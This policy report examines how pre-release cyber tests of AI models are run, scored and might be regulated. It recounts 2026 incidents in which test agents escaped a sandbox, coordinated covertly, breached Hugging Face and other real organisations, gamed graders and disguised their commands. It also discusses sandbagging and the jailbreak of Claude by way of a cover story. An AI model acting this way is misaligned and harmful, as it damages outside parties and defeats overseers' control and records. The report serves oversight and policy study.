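# Regulating the cyber testing of AI models before release

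## Why AI models are tested for hacking ability, and what overseeing the tests can mean

A pre-release cyber test measures an AI model's hacking ability before the developer offers the model to outside users. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests because some of their models can now find and exploit software weaknesses with little or no human help. Such cyber-capable models are useful both to people who protect computer systems and to those who attack them.

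The tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After the breach, how to oversee testing became a policy question separate from how to oversee release.

### Dual use

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the mistake, and a patch corrects it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it.

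Defenders and attackers both start by searching the code for possible mistakes and building a test case to show that a mistake is real. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker uses the mistake to break in. An ability that serves both purposes is called dual-use, and a developer can hardly remove the harmful uses without losing the useful ones.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected intruders using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical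 work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the final choice of what to steal.

The operators got this help by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. The claim was plausible because honest security testers ask for much the same things. Claude's errors also hampered the operation. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. The whole account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the company could see only how its own model was used.

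Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the same kind of ability for defence. They worked with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was then withholding from general release. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that they found 271 security bugs with the model and fixed them in Firefox 150. They rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Across all its methods, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

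These figures count bugs rather than working attacks. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must chain several together to get through the browser's layers of defence. Mozilla does not generally build exploits to find out which bugs could be used this way. Fixing the bugs also took human work, with more than 100 people contributing code.

That human labour is the weak point of the defensive case. Mozilla had the staff to keep up, but many maintainers of open-source software, often volunteers, lack the staff to do so. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing to search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had by then found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities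 of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 such vulnerabilities to their maintainers, who had patched 75. The company attributed the low number partly to many of the reports being recent and partly to patches it had failed to count. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier suspects that something is wrong with the data, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. But even if Anthropic's reading is correct, after a flaw is discovered, anyone else with a similar model can find and exploit it until it is repaired. The order in which people get access to such a model therefore matters a great deal.

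### Why developers test before release

A developer that wants to give defenders a head start has to know what its model can do before the public can use it. It also needs the test results to choose safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a model from doing or assisting harmful acts. OpenAI gives this as the purpose of its cyber tests in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

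OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a test result can lead to decisions about development and release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the level of hacking ability that its policy labels "Critical". At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. "Critical" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a company policy or a law requires stronger protection. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to other defenders afterwards. During one test, Astra had discovered two zero-days in real software, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the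 maintainers.

Test results also allow a developer to warn people outside the company. OpenAI said as early as 7 August that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. At the launch, it explained that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations, subject to conditions.

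Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that the chairman of the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting after the Mythos announcement. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, takes the officials' reaction as a sign that the danger was more than publicity.

### Why a test of hacking ability creates risk

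If a model refuses a tester's request to break into a practice system, the tester learns something about its refusal training but very little about its hacking ability. A determined attacker may get past the refusals, as the spies of 2025 did with a cover story, or steal the model and remove them. A test with every safeguard in place would have understated what those spies could get from the model.

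Testers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, a practice called elicitation. They give the model tools and more computing time, and reduce its refusals. Some use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's guardrails (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

Getting this information creates a safety risk, because during the test a highly capable model is instructed to attack something without the protections that the developer considers necessary for its customers. Much then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models that entered Hugging Face's systems were running under reduced safeguards. It later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would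 have prevented the breach. Outsiders have only the company's word for this. If OpenAI is right, the models were more dangerous to third parties during the test than they would have been in its public products.

OpenAI now accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

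Testing carries other hazards besides escape from the sandbox. A model without refusals is worth stealing, and Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee, or an outsider who gets in, could use one for their own attack. The test material can be dangerous too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cyber test using serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To do it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy these "zero-days" for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and told him that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would save the money, but the model would be searching other people's software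 instead of a practice system.

### Two meanings of oversight

People who call for oversight of cyber-capable models may want either of two things. One is review before release, in which an authority must examine a model or its test results before the developer may offer it to the public, to judge whether it is safe enough. The other is rules on testing, which treat the test itself as a hazardous activity and cover matters such as isolation, monitoring, authorisation and notice to others. Under these rules, the authority checks whether the developer can run the test without harming outsiders.

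A law can regulate the release of AI models without regulating how they are tested. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was, by OpenAI's later account, a research model that the company never intended to release. A law requiring approval before the release of any cyber-capable model would therefore not have required OpenAI to submit this one, and OpenAI could have run the same test in the same environment without breaking that law. However, OpenAI had called the model "pre-release" in July, so whether a release rule would have applied depends on how the developer describes its plans. Approval of a model's public version also would not, by itself, stop a developer from testing a stripped version of the same model.

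Rules on testing have the opposite gap, because they do not cover misuse of a model after its release. The spies used Claude Code in 2025, when Anthropic already offered it to the public, so even perfect isolation in Anthropic's laboratory would not have hindered them.

Public debate often conflates requiring tests with regulating how they are run. J.B. Branch's (2026) *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, responds to the July accident with a list of remedies, putting mandatory evaluations before deployment first. But the accident happened during an evaluation, so requiring evaluations without regulating how they are run could lead to more tests of the kind that went wrong. Branch also calls for cybersecurity standards and incident reports, which could cover the test environment if Congress wrote the requirements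 that way.

Other writers are concerned about harm from models that have not been released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher interviewed by Transformer, compares the July breach to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and kills people who were not on board. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

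Lawyers and policy writers apply the term "internal use" to everything a developer does with its own model before or without releasing it, including training and testing. Internal use may be growing in importance. Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies fear some of their models are too dangerous ever to release. A developer could keep such a model for years without ever going before a body that reviews releases.

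A rule on how developers use their models internally need not concern testing either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the developer to have offered the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Neither version would require a stronger sandbox.

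### Who tests and who oversees

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models. Outside evaluators, such as EquiStamp, also design, run or check tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

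In a 2025 report, written before the accidents of 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that government is trying to catch up. An authority that wants to judge a test may therefore have to learn how from the company that ran it.

### From voluntary to mandatory

Oversight of either kind can bind a developer loosely or tightly. Five forms mark out the range.

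| Form | What it means | What can follow if the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer writes its own rules and can change them | Criticism from staff, customers and the press |
| Voluntary agreement | The developer promises a government or other companies to do something, and may withdraw | Loss of trust or cooperation |
| Duty to disclose | A law obliges the developer to publish or file an account of what it does | A penalty for silence or false statements |
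| Audited standard | An independent auditor compares the developer's conduct with a written standard | A failed audit, and a penalty if a law requires compliance |
| Licence | The developer needs an authority's permission before it acts | Refusal or withdrawal of permission |

Actual rules do not always fit one row. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but, as Transformer reported in July 2026, it sets no minimum quality for what they do. Illinois has passed SB 315, which will add independent audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. Because the company sets the standard it is audited against, the law binds a developer less than the word "audit" suggests.

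Each form of oversight in the table can apply to a model's release or to the test. OpenAI changed its company policy on testing when it tightened the isolation of its test environments after July, and Anthropic made a voluntary decision about release when it held Mythos Preview back from the public. Ball argues against a licence that would cover frontier AI in general, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body and the power is too great to concentrate there, though he also doubts that leaving the industry alone will work. His objection about scope is weaker against a permit for one kind of dangerous test, because the authority would have to judge a containment plan rather than every possible use of the model.

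## How a cyber test is run before release, and what its result shows

An authority that oversees a cyber test or relies on its result needs to know how testers arrive at a score. They begin by stating a threat, such as a criminal who uses the model to turn a known software flaw into an attack, or a model that takes over a company network without human guidance. They choose tasks based on that threat and build an environment for the model to attack. They then set the model up to perform at its best, run it repeatedly, grade the attempts and compare the score with a capability threshold. Choices at each step can raise or lower the score.

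### What the model has to do

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", from a deliberately vulnerable system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks of this kind at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. Such tasks are easy to grade and repeat, but each tests only one skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

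In an exploit-writing benchmark, the tester gives the model a known flaw in real software, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. This is close to what an attacker does with a newly published vulnerability, but the test leaves out getting into the victim's network and avoiding detection.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. On a defended network, an early alarm could end the attack, so completing the range does not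 show that a model could beat a competent security team.

### ExploitGym, from set-up to score

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploit-writing benchmark that OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to models. It contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

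For each task, the model receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. The model must write an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. The target is in a separate environment and holds a flag that the model can reach only by running such code.

To measure the models' ability rather than their filters, the researchers used programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters for approved security research. They paired each model with a coding tool and gave it one two-hour attempt at each task. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while no other model solved more than 54. When the researchers turned OpenAI's ordinary filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, reducing its score to zero. GPT-5.5's score therefore depends on whether the test measures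 its ability or its public safeguards.

When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past the second hour, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. A short time limit therefore understates the stronger model's ability more than the weaker one's.

The main runs also pushed scores up by leaving out standard defences, such as randomising where a program's parts sit in memory. When the researchers turned these defences on and reran the solved tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. Scores can also be too high because a model has seen published flaws in its training data. On a different benchmark, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 100 to 39 per cent in a version without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Recall of published flaws may explain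 part of that drop, but the new tasks may also be harder.

### Why impossible tasks and automatic grading reward cheating

A captured flag shows that the model got in, but not which flaw it used. In the ExploitGym runs, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but in many cases the model used a different flaw from the one in the task. To identify these cases, Wang and colleagues had other AI models read the record of each successful attempt. The researchers compared two of these reviewing models with human reviewers on 58 attempts, and one agreed with the humans on all 58 and the other on 56.

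Whether the extra flags should count depends on the purpose of the test. A defender assessing how serious one particular flaw is should leave them out, but a tester assessing how dangerous the model is should probably count them, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

Automatic grading also creates an incentive to cheat. In training, developers reward a model for answers that a grader accepts. If the grader accepts a flag without checking where it came from, the model gets the same reward for looking up the answer as for writing an exploit. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the only way to score on an impossible task.

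ExploitGym probably contains many impossible tasks, because some real flaws cannot be exploited and the benchmark's designers do not have a worked solution for every task. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any of its models before the July breach. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by the commentator abstatisticalconsulting, estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks are possible, which would make at least 270 impossible. The two figures could both be right, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check which flaw a model had used, so its models may have solved some "impossible" tasks by exploiting a different flaw.

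During the July runs, 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another came from the unsolved 198. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with the non-profit METR, likewise found that the agents that tried to cheat had usually received an impossible task. (An agent here is one running copy of a model, working on its own task.)

A stricter grader would not remove the incentive. Most of the agents in the July incident already had the right flag, according to OpenAI. But some had read that ExploitGym also checks the method, so they kept attacking outside systems to satisfy a check that OpenAI was not using. Testers could instead let a model report, without losing points, that it has found no way in. But a model might then give up too soon. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.7 frequently stop early after judging a flaw unexploitable, and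 it solved only 7 tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had solved 15.

### Results on cyber ranges

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A release review that relied on the April results would have missed this improvement.

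The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it failed every attempt at "Zero Energy", a harder range that AISI presented in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and no planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that ran to completion.

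Zero Energy still lacked much of what protects a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team responded to the attack, that AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and that the small network had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended.

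Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the time horizon from a model's success rates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the result was 16 minutes.

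In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's measurements of software tasks, a related but broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, though in May AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

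One reason for the uncertainty is that the tasks had become too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

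Building harder tests takes time. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. At the February rate, the time horizon would have doubled while AISI was building it.

### What ten attempts can show

Most of the range results come from about ten attempts, so chance strongly affects them, and they give only a rough estimate of a model's probability of finishing the range. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval measures this uncertainty, assuming that the probability is fixed and the attempts are independent. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of 3 or more successes. The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5 per cent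 chance of 3 or fewer.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

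The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. If they were equally able, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. GPT-5.5's result has also changed. It was 2 in 10 in an earlier AISI report, according to Digital Watch.

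Even the low end of an interval can be worrying. An attacker whose model succeeds 7 per cent of the time, and who can try ten times without getting caught, has about an even chance of getting in at least once.

A run of failures also doesn't rule out later success. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 100 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 10 failures, it could be as high as 26 per cent, though the approximation gives 30.

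To show that the success rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. Help Net Security reports that the median cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy was $429. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $129,000. A frontier developer can afford that, but the result would apply to only one simulated network.

These margins matter if a law attaches duties to a threshold. Suppose a law required stronger protection for any model that finishes "The Last Ones" at least half the time. Based on the raw scores, it would cover the newer Mythos checkpoint but not the earlier one. But both intervals include 50 per cent, so the law would cover both checkpoints if it used the upper end of each interval and neither if it used the lower end.

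The rule would also affect how much testing developers do. If the lower end of the range counts, a developer can avoid the duties by running only a few attempts. Using the upper end would give developers a reason to test more, because uncertainty would make the duties more likely to apply. In its August warning about Astra, OpenAI likewise treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, and it drew on expert assessments as well as test results.

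A law would also have to specify the tasks, time limits and safeguards, because each can change the score. If it fixed them permanently, the test could soon become too easy for new models. A general word such as "hardened" would be too vague. AISI described Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra took it over in every completed run. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Whether Astra crosses a threshold worded this way would depend on whose targets the law referred to.

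### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model that completes a difficult attack can do so under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Some models also refuse tasks even with the filters off, because they were trained to refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks in this way, and each refusal counted as a failure. Better tools or human guidance could also raise scores. AISI therefore calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports.

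Drawing out a model's full ability takes effort, and a developer that would face new duties if the model scored above a threshold has a reason not to try very hard. A reviewer who sees a low score should therefore ask how much computing time the testers used, which tools they gave the model and how often it refused.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the July runs, OpenAI found that agents often reasoned about how to pass the grader, in order to raise their scores. A model with a reason to appear weak could use the same knowledge to fail on purpose, and more computing time would not correct the result. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but they cannot tell deliberate failure from inability by the score alone.

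### Ability and tendency

The tests described so far measure whether a model can attack when told to, but not how likely it is to attack without being asked. A highly capable model might stay within its instructions, while a weaker one might try forbidden shortcuts whenever it gets stuck.

In ExploitGym, a model is told to attack one specified program, and its score is based on the number of successful exploits. The score would not reveal that a model had also attacked a company not mentioned in the task, as happened in July. Redwood Research describes the main model involved in the July incident as highly persistent. Persistence helps a model solve hard tasks, so it can raise both the score and the danger.

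To measure a model's tendency to break rules, testers can give it a limited task, leave a forbidden shortcut within reach and count how often it takes the shortcut. They have to read the record of what the model did, because the final answer may look the same whether or not it broke the rule. Even after 100 attempts with no violation, the true rate could still be 3 per cent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, according to Redwood Research. At that scale, a 3 per cent rate would mean hundreds of violations.

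To review a model before release, an authority needs to know how the model tends to behave with its public safeguards on, whereas rules on testing depend on how it tends to behave with safeguards off, on hard tasks, in a sandbox that may have flaws. A developer could measure behavior with safeguards off in a small, closely watched environment before starting a large test of ability.

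## The tests of 2026 that reached real computer systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI disclosed cyber tests in which models had acted against real outside systems. OpenAI's models reached the internet by breaking out of an isolated environment. The testing company Irregular, working for three developers, had left an internet connection open by mistake. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access.

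### Isolation defeated by the model: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In its July runs of ExploitGym, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and its internal research model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

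The sandbox had no direct internet connection. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and got out of the sandbox through it. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI already had monitors that search a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI claims the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had tuned that monitoring to the behaviour seen in the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of what the earlier version would have caught.

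### How the agents behaved

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the package service. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there. METR found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them took part.

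The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR concluded that the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. The group was also disorderly. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another had blocked its work and ignored requests to pause.

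Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. In its first statement, OpenAI likewise described the agents as searching for test solutions. METR agrees that the agents wanted to cheat, but found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic grader worked. METR had better evidence than Hugging Face because it could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But there was so much material that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models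 involved, do much of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, because they expected the grader to read their transcripts. METR found clear evidence in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that an agent had disguised some of its commands. Every case it found was a small trial, and in the reasoning METR saw, the agents were trying to mislead the grader rather than human investigators. Even so, investigators have poor evidence if the tested model can alter the record.

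### The damage at Hugging Face and elsewhere

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI. They obtained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also downloaded a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

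The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised. They stored files and stolen credentials in a stranger's account at another service. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) linked four accounts on four services to the attack, and "a few" more to other evaluations. It gave no total but promised to keep notifying the owners of the services.

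OpenAI was also a victim, as agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. The company reports no effect on its customers' data.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI tools that sort through its security data, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines.

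On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were involved.

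The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, states that the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. The dates support part of each account. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert, but the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the connection to the attack, which Hugging Face had ended a week earlier.

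OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. Its technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and describes several signs that staff saw before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
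| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the package service, then signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. The decision of 27 June looks the worst in hindsight, because responders had by then connected the test to the message board and the misuse of the network. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems two weeks later.

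### How long the attack lasted

Reported lengths of the attack differ because they cover different activities. California's attorney general says it lasted roughly two and a half days, which matches the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline. The timeline also covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, a span of nearly four and a half days. The longer figure includes preparation on outside machines, since the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems only on 11 July, according to Dubach's account of the case. If the agents' moves against OpenAI's own network are included, the episode lasted from 8 to 19 July.

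Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports another OpenAI escape that month. A day before the admission, OpenAI had described how a pre-release model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused that model.

### Isolation absent by mistake: the tests at Irregular

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

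All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments linked to Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. Claude therefore did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and it used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

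Four of the runs harmed the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real web address. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, expecting the fictional target to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application.

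Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The earliest dates from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. Without the review, at least these two might never have learned of it.

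A similar accident happened in tests of OpenAI's models at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one model had exploited a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, and by early August it had found no damage beyond the site's own data.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson traced Meta's case to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", which is fair, since the models used an open connection.

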